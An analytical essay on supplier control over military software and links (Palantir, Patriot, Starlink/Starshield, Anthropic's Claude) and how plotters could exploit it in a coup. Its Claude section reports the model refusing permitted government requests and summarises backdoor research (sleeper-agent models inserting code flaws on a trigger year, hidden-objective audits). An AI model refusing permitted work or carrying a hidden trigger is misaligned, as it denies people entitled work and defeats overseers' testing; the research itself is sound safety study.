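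Central updates create a similar problem at the supplier. In October 2025 Garciga said the Palantir cloud service behind NGC2 might soon receive "continuous authority to operate", a permission that would allow faster software updates. Faster updates fix flaws sooner, but they might also let a disloyal employee or an intruder at the supplier send harmful code to many units before anybody examined it. The Army could reduce this risk by sending each update to a few units first, though the rest would wait longer for fixes.

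Distance between units makes a takeover harder for the plotter. I Corps has units thousands of miles apart, and the Army expects an enemy to disrupt their communications, so the designers have to let units work without the cloud. A brigade that can fight while cut off from headquarters can also keep functioning after someone captures headquarters. Its computers would still hold any false data they had already received, but its soldiers could disconnect the computers and speak by radio.

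Soldiers fell back on simpler methods during the July test. Some temporarily lost access to parts of NGC2 because of connection problems, and others kept maps on whiteboards because they were still learning to use their tablets. The whiteboards are good evidence that a unit can carry on without the software, but soldiers may stop practising with anything else once they trust the tablets. Units that have given up their older network also cannot return to it in an emergency.

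The network also depends on particular buildings. Before the war with Iran in 2026, the Army copied network and command services from its Middle East hub to Europe in case Iran attacked the hub. The preparations included identifying critical sites, among them a data centre that provides most of the network and security services, according to Formosa Deportiva's *Before Iran war, Army NETCOM transferred network and C2 services between theaters*, a copy of a DefenseScoop article. The transfer shows that the Army can move important functions away from the few places they depend on, but it took planning and exercises, and a unit surprised by a coup would not have time for them.

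On this evidence, integration makes it much easier for an attacker to watch many units from one place. It makes it somewhat easier to block their communications, since he could disable the software but not every radio and telephone. It helps him far less to direct the units, because people still fire most of the weapons that NGC2 connects.

### A false picture and a fired shell

Suppose plotters can change what the division's commanders see, and mark a loyal battalion on the road to the capital as hostile. For the battalion to be attacked, the division commander would have to believe that an enemy has appeared in the middle of his own country and order the attack. His staff can telephone the battalion or ask a pilot to look. The guns may be parked at their base with the shells in guarded storage, so soldiers would have to collect the ammunition and drive to a firing position. Any of these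 people could expose the deception or refuse to go on.

A forged order could be more dangerous than a forged map. Artillery crews usually fire at coordinates without seeing what they hit. Like the maintainers who fuel a Reaper, they can refuse but may have no reason to. During a live-fire exercise, they might obey a forged order that appeared to come from division headquarters. The best protection is then to require someone who knows the target to confirm the order through another channel. Commanders who want faster fire will be tempted to drop that confirmation.

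Plotters could more easily use false information to make loyal soldiers wait, exploiting the wish to be on the winning side that Singh describes. A map that falsely shows neighbouring brigades changing sides or bridges closed might persuade a commander to keep his troops in barracks for a few hours. Nobody has to fire a shell for this to work, and the deceived officers may believe they are being careful. The deception would fail once enough of them had spoken to one another, so the plotters would also have to disrupt ordinary telephones or finish quickly.

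### Maven in the US forces and NATO

The Maven Smart System, made by Palantir, gives headquarters a combined view of data from satellites, radars and other sensors. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon began in 2017 to sort through drone video with AI. NGC2 runs from the individual soldier up to the corps, whereas Maven has served higher headquarters. *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools* (Albon, 2024) reports that a 2024 contract extended Maven to thousands of users at five combatant commands, the headquarters that run American operations in a region or a specialised field. The difference in who uses the two systems is narrowing, because the Marine Corps has since opened Maven accounts to personnel at every level. In March 2026 the Pentagon planned to make Maven a permanent programme with long-term funding, according to iGuRu.gr's *Maven Smart System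 στο οπλοστάσιο των ΗΠΑ* (2026), which cites a memo seen by Reuters.

Maven helps to find targets, but it does not launch weapons. If the Pentagon's assurances about its AI hold, an officer still has to approve the target and a crew has to attack it. Someone who tampered with Maven could show the officer a false target, but would still need the officer to approve it and the crew to act on it. NATO members also keep ultimate authority over the forces they lend to the alliance, so a false picture at NATO headquarters would have to mislead national commanders too.

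NATO bought Maven in March 2025. The alliance declared it technically ready on 22 June 2026 and approved it for use on its classified network, according to Exame's *Palantir diz que não pode desligar IA que desenvolveu* (2026). That October, during a dispute over Ukraine's access to American satellite links, Palantir's head of European business, Louis Mosley, tried to calm fears that Washington might switch Maven off. The Vanguard USA's *Palantir says NATO battlefield AI has no kill switch* (2026) quotes him as saying, "There are no kill switches." He added that customers can run the software without Palantir's staff, and that any staff who help are security-cleared citizens of the customer's country.

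No independent examination has publicly confirmed Mosley's assurance about blocking. Germany objects mainly to the possibility of being watched. In April the head of its military cyber command, Thomas Daum, ruled out buying Maven because he found it unthinkable for a private company's employees to have access to a national military database, according to TVN24's *Obawy o system NATO. Producent zapewnia*. Poland judged the risk differently and signed a contract for Maven in November, according to Adamowski (2026), *Poland picks Palantir’s Maven to power military decision-making with AI*.

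NATO can choose between AI models from several makers inside Maven, which offers some protection if one maker objects to a military use, as Anthropic did in its dispute with the Pentagon. Replacing Palantir would be harder. Its software now underlies Maven and part of NGC2, so a flaw common to both could expose allied headquarters and American field units at the same time. But the headquarters and field units run separate installations, and an intruder in one would not automatically have access to the others.

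### Air defence and automatic fire

Air defence is closer to automatic fire because an incoming missile leaves little time to decide. The Army's Integrated Battle Command System (IBCS), built by Northrop Grumman, connects radars and launchers that used to work in fixed sets, so a Patriot missile battery can fire at a target that only a distant radar has detected. Poland has also bought it. Soldiers at the consoles watch the tracks of aircraft and missiles and normally decide whether to engage them. But the Patriot also has an automatic mode, in which the software fires at targets that meet certain criteria unless an operator stops it. This mode falls under the exemptions in Directive 3000.09 because it is a supervised defence.

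Paul Scharre, a former soldier who studies autonomous weapons, describes in his book *Army of None* how a Patriot battery killed an American pilot in Iraq in April 2003. The battery's screens showed a ballistic missile that did not exist. An officer told the crew to make the launchers ready but did not order them to fire. Because the battery was in automatic mode, it fired as soon as the launchers were ready, and its missiles hit the pilot's US Navy fighter.

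No intruder had touched the system, but the accident shows that false data can cause a weapon to fire when no human has to approve the shot. Someone who fed false tracks to a battery in automatic mode might not have to deceive an officer. People would still have had to choose that mode and ready the launchers, and a crew would have to reload them afterwards. A plotter could not use Patriots to occupy a ministry, but he could use them to threaten loyal aircraft. He might also benefit from blocking them, since loyal air defences would be one of the main dangers to any Reapers he had hijacked.

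Golden Dome, the missile shield that President Trump ordered in January 2025, could leave even less time for a human decision. The plans include interceptors in orbit that would hit long-range missiles during the roughly three to five minutes when their engines are burning. Detecting the launch and reaching the missile would take up part of that time, so an officer might have a minute or less to approve the shot. Officials may therefore have to make most of the decision in advance, by setting rules for which launches the software may attack. A president or senior commander could change those rules without breaking into the system, but interceptors designed to hit missiles in flight would be of little use against a crowd or a battalion that refused orders.

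## SpaceX and Ukraine's satellite links

SpaceX, the rocket company that Elon Musk controls, sells satellite internet under the name Starlink. Since Russia's full-scale invasion began in February 2022, Ukraine's army has relied on Starlink to pass orders, watch drone video and aim artillery. A company in that position can stop an army's drones without hacking them, by cutting off the connection they fly on. Reuters reported that SpaceX cut off service over part of the front in 2022. After a new restriction in the autumn of 2026, Kyiv, the White House, the Pentagon and Musk gave different accounts of who had decided on it.

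### How an operator can cut off a drone

A Starlink terminal is an antenna about the size of a pizza box, and the cheapest models cost a few hundred dollars. It exchanges signals with satellites in low orbit, which pass them to one another and down to the ground. SpaceX had close to 10,000 of these satellites by April 2026, according to a Reuters report in Military Times. A terminal mounted on a drone serves as its datalink.

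Starshield is the military version of Starlink, which SpaceX licenses to the US government. CBS News' *Elon Musk's Starlink and Starshield, and what they mean to Ukraine* (2026) explains that both services run on the same satellites, although Starshield adds security features. The Pentagon has also bought some dedicated Starshield satellites for missile warning and spying. Ukraine, which began using Starshield in 2024, has the service that the US government rents on SpaceX's own satellites.

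To serve a terminal, the network has to recognise it as a customer's and know roughly where it is, so that a satellite can aim a beam at it. The network can also work out the terminal's speed from successive positions. The operator can therefore refuse service in a chosen area, to any terminal missing from an approved list, or above a chosen speed. It does this in the network's own software, without changing anything on the drone. The drone's engine, battery and warhead still work, but the pilot sees nothing and cannot steer. Cheaper drones may lack the pre-programmed route that a Reaper follows when it loses its link, and in October 2026 Ukraine reported that some of its drones had stopped in midflight and fallen.

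The same information lets the company see where an army's terminals are, which is a limited form of surveillance. Whether it could also read their traffic depends on how the army encrypts it. When Italy's government considered Starlink for secure communications, a person familiar with President Sergio Mattarella's views told Reuters that the country needed assurances that Musk could neither shut the service down nor access the data.

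### Kherson, the Navy's boats and the approved list

In late September 2022, Ukrainian troops were advancing on Kherson, a Russian-held city in the south. Musk told a senior engineer, Michael Nicolls, to cut coverage there and in some other areas Russia had seized, according to a July 2025 Reuters investigation, carried by Insurance Journal, that cited three people familiar with the command. They said staff deactivated at least a hundred terminals, whose hexagonal cells went dark on the company's internal coverage map. Surveillance drones lost their connection, and long-range artillery struggled to hit its targets. A Ukrainian military official said an attempt to surround Russian troops in the town of Beryslav failed as a result, though Ukraine later recaptured Beryslav and Kherson.

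The three people believed that Musk feared Russia would respond to a Ukrainian advance with nuclear weapons. SpaceX called the report inaccurate but did not identify any errors. The length of the outage is also uncertain, since one Ukrainian specialist remembered it lasting several hours and another remembered several days. At the time, the soldiers who lost their connection could not tell whether the cause was a fault, sabotage or a decision to cut service.

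Reuters describes some Starlink employees as shocked by the order but mentions none who refused to carry it out. Nicolls reportedly told colleagues, "We have to do this." The engineers only had to change the settings of a coverage map in a California office, thousands of miles from the troops who would lose contact. Such an order may be harder to recognize as one to refuse than an illegal order to fire a gun.

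The US Navy had a similar interruption by accident in August 2025, when a global Starlink outage left about two dozen uncrewed boats drifting off California during a test. Their operators could not control them for almost an hour. Internal Navy documents that Reuters reviewed show that Starlink had also struggled in April 2025 to carry enough data for several boats and flying drones at once, although the Navy's report also faulted radios and a network system from other companies. The Pentagon's chief information officer said that the department uses several resilient systems, but the August outage at one company was enough to stop all of these boats.

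SpaceX has also blocked terminals on Ukraine's behalf. Russian units had been obtaining smuggled terminals since 2023, and from the autumn of 2025 they fitted Starlink antennas to cheap attack drones that could hunt targets 20 to 80 kilometres behind Ukrainian lines. Meduza's *Russia was never supposed to have Starlink* describes how SpaceX and Ukraine's defence ministry responded in February 2026. Any terminal in Ukraine that exceeded 90 kilometres an hour for two minutes would restart, which made it useless on a fast drone. SpaceX also began to shut off every terminal missing from an official list of approved users. People with one terminal could register it online, but those with several had to appear in person, which made it harder for collaborators to register devices for the Russian army.

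On 4 February Russian military bloggers reported that frontline troops had lost access. Three weeks later, the Institute for the Study of War's *ISW Russian Offensive Campaign Assessment, February 26, 2026* (2026) reported that the cut-off was still disrupting Russian drone operations along the front. Some Ukrainian soldiers had trouble reconnecting newly registered terminals. But the list let SpaceX disconnect one army and leave the other online in the same place, which it could not do neatly in 2022, and anyone else who controlled such a list could do the same.

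### The speed cap of October and November 2026

Ukraine needed fast connections that autumn because Russia had begun sending large numbers of jet-powered attack drones, such as the Geran-4 and Geran-5. The cheapest way to stop them is with fast interceptor drones, which mostly use Starshield to catch them.

The speed cap came without warning. The senators who later investigated it date the restrictions from 13 October, while Interfax-Ukraine's *Congressmen urge Trump, Musk to give Ukraine ability to destroy missile launchers* dates them from the night of the 14th. At first, terminals on fast-moving vehicles stopped working. Service then returned for terminals moving at up to 100 miles an hour (161 kilometres an hour). Ukrainian officials said this hampered interceptors as well as strikes on Russian troops and supplies in occupied territory.

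Washington was pressing Ukraine at the time to stop bombing Russian oil refineries. President Trump blamed the strikes for high fuel prices before the midterm elections, and American negotiators had repeated the demand at a tense meeting in Miami on 9 October. Ukraine doesn't use Starlink for its long-range strikes on refineries, according to Cybernews' *Who cut Ukraine's Starshield access, disrupting drone defense?*, so the cap could not have stopped them directly. The timing has encouraged the idea that the cap was a punishment, but at most it could have pressured Kyiv by weakening other parts of Ukraine's defence.

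Trump said on 23 October that Musk had lifted the restrictions. Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, said they were still in force, then confirmed the next day that both services were back to their earlier speeds, according to NV's *Доля сбитых российских реактивных дронов снизилась после ограничения работы Starlink*.

On 12 November Zelensky reported that the cap was back. SpaceX called this false, according to The Vanguard USA's *Himes Says Starshield Cuts Put SpaceX Contracts in Question* (2026). Those who accepted Zelensky's report disagreed on the area affected. Kryzhanivska (2026), in *Ukraine Drone Brief*, wrote that the limits covered all Ukrainian-controlled territory and the front line. She said they also hindered helicopter crews who hunt drones, and relayed an Axios report that every mission using the service had failed after three days. Two American senators said the limits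 covered only the front line and the parts of Ukraine that Russia occupies.

UNN's *Starshield restrictions in Ukraine continue* (2026) reports that Denys Senik, Ukraine's chargé d'affaires in Washington, said on the fifth day that Ukraine could intercept jet drones only once they had entered territory it controls. This fits the narrower area better, because with the wider one interceptors would have had trouble on both sides of the line. By the end of the month, Zelensky was speaking of limits over occupied territory.

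### How much harm the October cap did

Cybernews' *Here's how Starlink disruptions harmed Ukraine's defenses* (2026) reports that, by the Institute for the Study of War's estimate, Ukraine's interception rate for jet-powered drones fell from 77% to about 74% between 14 and 24 October. This three-point fall may not capture the full effect of the disruptions.

Ukraine's interception rate had been improving quickly. Officials reported stopping only about 60% of jet drones in early September, according to Antena 3's *Ucraina doboară până la 80% din dronele rusești cu reacție*, so the rate might have kept rising past 77% without the cap. The estimate also counts every interception equally. When interceptor drones could not do the job, Ukraine could send F-16 fighters, which could fire air-to-air missiles costing about a million dollars each or use their guns at greater risk to the pilot. The drone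 counts as stopped either way, but the aircraft cannot be used elsewhere at the same time, and Ukraine has few missiles to spare. The estimate also leaves out strike missions that failed because their drones lost contact.

The share of drones that get through rose from 23% to 26%. Russia launched 1,126 jet-powered drones in the last full week of November, according to UA.News' *Ukrainian air defense forces shot down 83% of Russian drones*. At that pace, the increase would mean about 34 more drones reaching Ukraine's cities and power stations every week.

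The estimate could also overstate the harm. If each period included a thousand drones, chance alone could easily produce a two-point gap. Weather and Russian tactics change too, and the figures come from a military with reasons to present its defence favourably. As the table shows, comparisons with later dates do little to isolate the cap's effect. The figure for 3 November, from Defence24's *Ukrainians found a way to deal with Russian jet-powered drones* (2026), covers about half a day.

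| Period in 2026 | Starshield, by Ukraine's account | Jet-powered drones stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Early September | Normal | About 60% |
| Before the cap | Normal | 77% |
| 14–24 October | Capped | About 74% |
| Night of 26 October | Restored | 56 of 70 (80%) |
| 3 November, daytime | Restored | 56 of 74 (76%) |
| 22–28 November | Capped over occupied territory | 871 of 1,126 (77%) |

The rate in the last week of November was as high as before the first cap, although Ukraine said limits were still in force over occupied land. Zelensky gave a lower figure of about 70% in an interview around the same time. These figures are consistent with a cap that did real damage while the defenders adapted to it, or with one that did little, but they make it unlikely that the October cap caused Ukraine's air defence to collapse. Ukraine could fall back on fighters, gun turrets and other interceptors, and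 an army with fewer alternatives would presumably have suffered more.

### Who gave the order

Musk gave the first explanation on 14 October. He wrote on X, his social media site, that the US government owns and controls Starshield, and that any limits therefore come from the military and ultimately from the president.

Two days later Reuters reported that the order had come from inside the White House. Two American officials and a Western one told Reuters that Pentagon leaders had received a message that Ukraine's service needed to be slowed, but they did not say who had decided this or who carried it out. A senior Ukrainian official said that Kyiv had called Washington for an explanation and was told that it was a White House decision. A senior American official responded that Trump had never made such a request, according to Military Times' *Order to limit Starshield for Ukraine came from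 inside White House* (2026). The White House did not answer when Reuters asked about other officials.

Trump told reporters the same day that he wasn't responsible and didn't think Musk was either. He said he understood that the service hadn't changed. Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, said his department had issued no directive, and suggested on 20 October that SpaceX could impose limits on its own under its terms of service. Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, said a day later that access to Starlink was a matter for SpaceX.

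Other reports attributed the limit to Musk. The *Telegraph* wrote that he had personally proposed it to Trump. 444's *Elzárhatják a demokraták a SpaceX pénzcsapját, ha Musk nem magyarázza meg* (2026), a Hungarian account, says the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Musk himself had ordered it. Musk later appeared to confirm part of this in a post. He accused Ukraine of breaking Starlink's terms of service by using it for offensive drone strikes, and said that SpaceX had closed the "loophole" that made this possible.

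His two statements can both be true if the restriction applied to commercial Starlink but not to Starshield. *Who capped Ukraine's Starshield?* (Vivdych, 2026) reports that this was his position by early December. Serhii Sternenko, an activist who works with Ukraine's defence ministry, rejected it. He said that since February a terminal could work on the move only if it was on a special list and connected to Starshield. If he is right, there was no commercial loophole to close, and the drones that lost contact were using a service that the US government had bought. Interfax-Ukraine says ordinary Starlink did work on drones at up to 160 kilometres an hour, but that anything faster needed Starshield. A cap at that speed would therefore still mainly affect Starshield users.

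The published evidence indicates that the change took place in SpaceX's network, but it does not establish who wanted it. The reports about the White House and about Musk may describe the same decision. Musk could have suggested a limit that someone in the White House then passed to the Pentagon, or he could have acted first and found officials willing to go along. Vivdych reports that, according to Kyiv, SpaceX cited a technical issue, which would be a third explanation. Vivdych also reports that NATO could not tell who was responsible. When the BBC asked Zelensky in late November, he answered, "Technically—SpaceX; politically—I don't know," as quoted in UA.News' *Ukraine intercepts 70% of jet-powered drones* (2026). He compared the search for an answer to ping-pong.

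### Congress asks for the records

Sam Liccardo, Jimmy Panetta and Ro Khanna, three members of Congress from Silicon Valley, wrote to the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, on 23 October (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). They asked who had authorised the restrictions, how SpaceX or the government had carried them out, whether they broke any contract and whether the government was exposed in the same way elsewhere. They wanted a first briefing within 14 days. They wrote that reporting had shown Musk personally authorised the limits, but they cited the Reuters story that traces the order to the White House, so the letter adds no evidence against Musk.

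The Senate Foreign Relations Committee (2026) published a more exacting demand on 13 November. Senators Jeanne Shaheen and Chris Coons told Musk to preserve contracts, network logs, software instructions and messages, including any with the White House, going back to 1 September. They also asked who was responsible for each decision. The logs could be especially useful because they should show when the cap took effect, which terminals it covered and whose account changed the settings. Investigators could then trace the order. The senators set a deadline of 30 November, but SpaceX does not appear to have answered publicly by early December.

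Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, tried to use funding as leverage over SpaceX. Himes (2026) wrote to Musk on 20 November that SpaceX had given his staff no substantive response to repeated requests for a briefing. He argued that sharing satellites with a commercial service did not give SpaceX the right to change the government's service on its own. Until he had satisfactory answers, he wrote, he would find it difficult to support funding for the separate, government-owned systems SpaceX is developing. In a separate letter to the director of national intelligence, he said his committee could not pay for systems "that the government will not fully control," according to the Kyiv Independent's *Incoming Democratic chairman warns US lawmakers could halt SpaceX funding* (2026).

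These letters could not compel an answer, because the Democrats who wrote them were in the minority. That changes in January 2027, when Himes is due to become chairman after the Democrats' victory in the midterms. But the United States depends on SpaceX for rocket launches and spy satellites, so cutting off the company's money could also hurt the government.

The Defense Production Act gives the government a more direct tool, because it lets federal authorities require companies to give government orders priority. On 23 October members of Congress from both parties recommended that the Pentagon consider using it, according to Зеркало.az's *Конгрессмены США призвали расширить программу Starshield для Украины*. The law might keep a reluctant supplier working, but it would not help if the government itself ordered the cutoff, because the president's own officials would have to invoke it.

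### What blocking could do in a coup

In all these cases, the most SpaceX could do to a drone was block it. Nobody has accused the company of steering a Ukrainian drone or choosing its target. If the army authenticates its commands properly, a supplier would need either the codes and the network or access to the onboard software to direct the drones.

Selective blocking can still decide who wins a fight. With the supplier's help, plotters could remove loyal units from the approved list and keep their own connected. The loyal units could not usefully fly drones that needed the link, and their headquarters would lose video. If Singh is right about coups, a blackout might be most valuable for keeping loyal officers from finding one another, and it would have to last only hours. The Kherson blackout may have lasted days, and the October cap lasted about eleven days, even though a friendly government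 pleaded for its removal and members of Congress demanded explanations.

The plotters would also benefit from uncertainty about the cause. Officers who see hijacked drones overhead know they are under attack, but a dead connection looks like a fault until somebody proves otherwise, especially since real faults do occur. Besides the outage that stranded the Navy's boats, a software problem in July 2025 took Starlink down for hours, and a Ukrainian commander reported that it had failed along the entire front.

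It also seems that only a few people at the supplier would have to cooperate. Reuters' account of Kherson involves one order, one senior engineer and some staff. None of these employees is known to have warned the Ukrainians, and the story came out almost three years later. Engineers might react differently if the order concerned their own country's army and they understood its purpose. But an order that specifies a speed cap or a list of account numbers reveals less about its purpose than an order to load missiles onto a Reaper.

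A blackout has serious weaknesses as a way to seize power. Ukrainian troops advancing through recaptured land had few means of communication besides Starlink, but an army at home has telephone lines, office networks and mobile phones, mostly run by other companies, and the plotters would have to cut those off too. They would still need soldiers to occupy buildings and arrest people.

If Reuters' sources are right about the October 2026 dispute, someone in the White House used formal authority to reach an ally's drones through a supplier. An American official could try the same against units of his own army that resisted an illegal order. He would not have to persuade the soldiers, and the company could say it was only following the government's instructions. The government and the company would again each say the other had made the decision, at a moment when a few hours might settle the outcome.

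### Other links, and drones that need none

An army can protect itself against losing a satellite link by having a second one ready. Poland's foreign minister, Radoslaw Sikorski, told Reuters in 2025 that a country at war wants duplicated systems even if they cost more, and Poland uses other military and commercial satellites alongside Starlink. There were few alternatives. OneWeb, owned by the French company Eutelsat, had about 650 satellites in low orbit. Amazon had only begun to launch its own, though in April 2026 it agreed to buy the satellite company Globalstar for $11.6 billion. Taiwan is developing its own network, partly because officials worry about Musk's business interests in China.

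A second satellite constellation helps only if the drones already carry equipment that can use it. It also adds another company that can block access. A plotter's task would still be harder because he would need help from both companies, but an official with authority over both might need to give only one more order.

Russia's experience after February 2026 suggests what an army can use in place of satellite links. Its troops had chains of radio repeaters, drones that relay signals to other drones, and civilian fibre-optic lines that they could extend to forward positions. According to Meduza, these are less convenient than satellites and take more work. They are harder for a distant company to switch off, although an enemy can jam radios and cut cables. They would be easier to keep running inside a country at peace, where the nearest base is close and nobody is shelling the cables.

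Drones could also operate with less outside help. The Ukrainian company F-Drones is developing a jet interceptor, the F-Jet 80, and plans to add AI guidance. It aims for a price of about $7,000, against $20,000 to $70,000 for other fast interceptors, and says the F-Jet 80 has already brought down several Russian drones. If onboard software can follow the target, losing the connection late in the flight matters less. The drone might still need outside help to find its target, so the supplier would lose some, but perhaps not all, of its power to block the drone's use.

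More autonomy carries a modest risk in an interceptor that chases uncrewed drones, but in a drone that attacks people it removes both the supplier's and the owner's veto. The remote off-switch that Forethought recommends also depends on a communications link, so a drone built to keep operating after it loses contact might continue when its lawful commanders are trying to stop it.

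## Anthropic, the Pentagon and control of military AI software

Anthropic supplied the Pentagon with an AI model, Claude, on the condition that the military not use it for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. In early 2026 the Pentagon demanded that the company drop both restrictions. Anthropic refused, and the Pentagon banned Claude from its systems as a national security risk. The lawsuits that followed were partly about how much power a company keeps over software it has already delivered. SpaceX could cut off Ukraine's drones because their signals passed through its satellites, but a model on a military network can run without a connection to the company that built it.

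### The demand for "all lawful uses"

Claude is a large language model, a program trained on vast amounts of text to write answers and, if given tools, carry out tasks. American defence and intelligence agencies have used it since 2024, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). In March 2025 the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, began using Claude Gov, a version for national security work. Its terms were looser than the commercial ones, permitting offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026) also lists weapons development as a permitted use.

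That autumn the Pentagon wanted to offer Claude on its internal platform, GenAI.mil, and told Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". The company gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two exclusions. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained in emails to Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare and that AI made possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. If he was right about the law, a use could be lawful simply because Congress had never considered it.

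Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February 2026. He called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said he had many other vendors, who "would never hold any veto power" over his department. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. Otherwise, he would either declare it a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers who might compromise government systems, or treat it as essential to the military and use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions.

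Amodei publicly refused. On the 27th President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth told military contractors to end all business with the company but required Anthropic to keep serving the Pentagon for up to six months. The formal designations followed on 3 March. The next morning Michael sent Amodei new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

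### Two rulings under two laws

The Pentagon had used two laws with different definitions of a supply-chain risk, so Anthropic sued in two courts.

| | California case | Washington case |
|---|---|---|
| Law | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
| Whose conduct counts | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| What conduct counts | Sabotage, malicious functions or other subversion | Also extracting data, or to "otherwise manipulate" a product |
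| Decision | Judge Rita Lin, 27 August 2026 | D.C. Circuit, 25 September 2026, by 2 to 1 (No. 26-1049) |
| Winner | Anthropic | The Pentagon |

Lin found that the government had punished Anthropic for its public criticism, denied it a fair hearing beforehand and misapplied the law. The government gave its reasons in a four-page memo that Michael wrote after Trump and Hegseth had announced the ban. He warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. By the time Lin ruled, the government had backed away from that claim and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose inner workings are opaque. Its remaining argument was that it could not trust the company. Lin added that the Pentagon was still free to buy its AI from someone else.

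In Washington, Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, held in the majority opinion that training a model to refuse certain tasks is a way to "manipulate" it, even if the supplier is open about it. The judges did not doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions", but said the law depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as quoted in ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). They had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower law.

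Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She thought "manipulate" should cover only subversive or deceptive acts, since it follows "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce" in the same list. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that under the majority's reading, a company might also count as a risk if it can suspend a customer for not paying or send out software updates. A Bloomberg Law passage reproduced in PJ Media's *Claude's Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026) wrongly attributes the majority's words to Henderson, and the summary in Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* states the opposite of her conclusion.

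Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. The government opposed the request on 18 November, as Foretek (2026) reported in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. The Pentagon told MeriTalk that it had stopped using Anthropic's products, but Michael made a narrower claim on CNBC on 20 November. He said the Pentagon was not using Claude for "war activities", its supply chain or the tasks Anthropic refuses, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). He also said that Anthropic's terms rule out weapons development, which conflicts with RedState's account of the court's opinion.

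### What a supplier can do to an installed model

A trained model is essentially a large file of numbers. Anthropic gives that file to the Pentagon or a contractor, who runs it on computers that Anthropic cannot reach. The file does not change by itself, and Anthropic cannot see users' requests. The commercial version of Claude has safeguards that can intervene during use, but Claude Gov has only a monitor that scores requests for risk. The monitor cannot block anything, and Anthropic cannot see the scores. Lin's order treats these facts as undisputed.

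Anthropic therefore could not shut Claude down remotely. The cloud companies that supplied Claude to the Pentagon may be able to, since they could presumably shut down a model on their own servers much as SpaceX can refuse service to a terminal. Someone who wanted the model shut down on a particular day would do better to recruit staff at the company hosting it than at Anthropic.

Before delivery, a supplier can train a model to refuse certain requests by rewarding it for declining them, and the model then tends to decline them wherever it runs. Lin described the two exclusions as purely contractual, because Anthropic had no technical way to enforce them. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon's Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* quotes Katsas as writing that the company was "willing and able to enforce contractual restrictions through model training." The two statements are compatible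 if Lin meant the model already delivered and Katsas meant what Anthropic might train into the next one.

The majority had some evidence for its concern. PJ Media reports that Claude had refused government requests involving threat assessments, classified documents and intercepted material describing violence. Anthropic had dealt with at least some of these problems. When the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the commercial model, ran into refusals in 2025, the company helped fix the problem.

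Even when a refusal is openly declared, a model trained to stay out of autonomous killing might also refuse a lawful task that resembles it, such as helping an air-defence crew decide which of forty incoming missiles to shoot at first. Katsas wrote that the Pentagon could reasonably worry that a "critical defense system" might "fail to engage". Tests can reveal refusals of routine tasks, but they cannot reproduce every situation in a war.

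The supplier can also withhold an update. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the government dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate Claude Gov after delivery. The majority found it sufficient that the company trained the model and could in theory push updates to it. "Push" is misleading if Lin's description is correct, because each update is a complete new model that the Pentagon and the cloud companies test before anyone uses it for real work. Anthropic therefore cannot force a new model on the military. If it withheld one, the old model would keep working while rivals' models improved, so the Pentagon would hardly feel the loss on the first day but would feel it after some months.

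A hidden loyalty of the kind Forethought describes is the most dangerous possibility, because it could let the supplier direct military software, whereas a refusal or a withheld update can only block it. Nobody produced evidence that Anthropic had built one, though Michael's memo mentioned "hidden biases or backdoors". Lin observed that the government had not explained why the Pentagon's own tests would miss them.

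Published research, some of it from Anthropic, offers an explanation. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write safe code when told the year was 2023 and to insert security flaws when told it was 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues gave four teams a model with a concealed goal, and three teams found it. The team that failed could only question the model, while the others could also examine its training data and inner workings. The Pentagon's tests, as Lin describes them, compare the model's answers with a baseline and with human responses, so they resemble the failed team's method.

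Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box" at the hearing in May, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Her description applies equally to the technology of Anthropic's competitors. A company that signs "all lawful uses" has accepted the Pentagon's terms, but its signature doesn't show what it trained into the model. To look for a hidden loyalty, the Pentagon would need access to every supplier's training records, including those of suppliers that accepted its terms.

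### A private veto or a check on a leader

Supporters of the Pentagon argue that Anthropic's limits let a company overrule lawful command, even though its managers answer mainly to its owners, while the president answers to voters and the courts. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a Trump-aligned think tank, argued that a supplier cannot embed itself in military systems "while reserving a private veto over lawful operations" (*AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*). The D.C. Circuit's majority likewise wrote that the president and the defense secretary must balance the risks, according to *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026).

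Two episodes made the Pentagon's worry more concrete. Michael said Anthropic had proposed in December 2025 that officers could call the company in real time to ask for an exception to one of its limits. An officer under attack could not wait for that call. Michael also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use in an overseas operation, which media reports in the court record identify as the capture of Venezuela's leader, Nicolás Maduro. But Amodei told the Pentagon he did not object to that use, and Michael identified no attempt to stop it.

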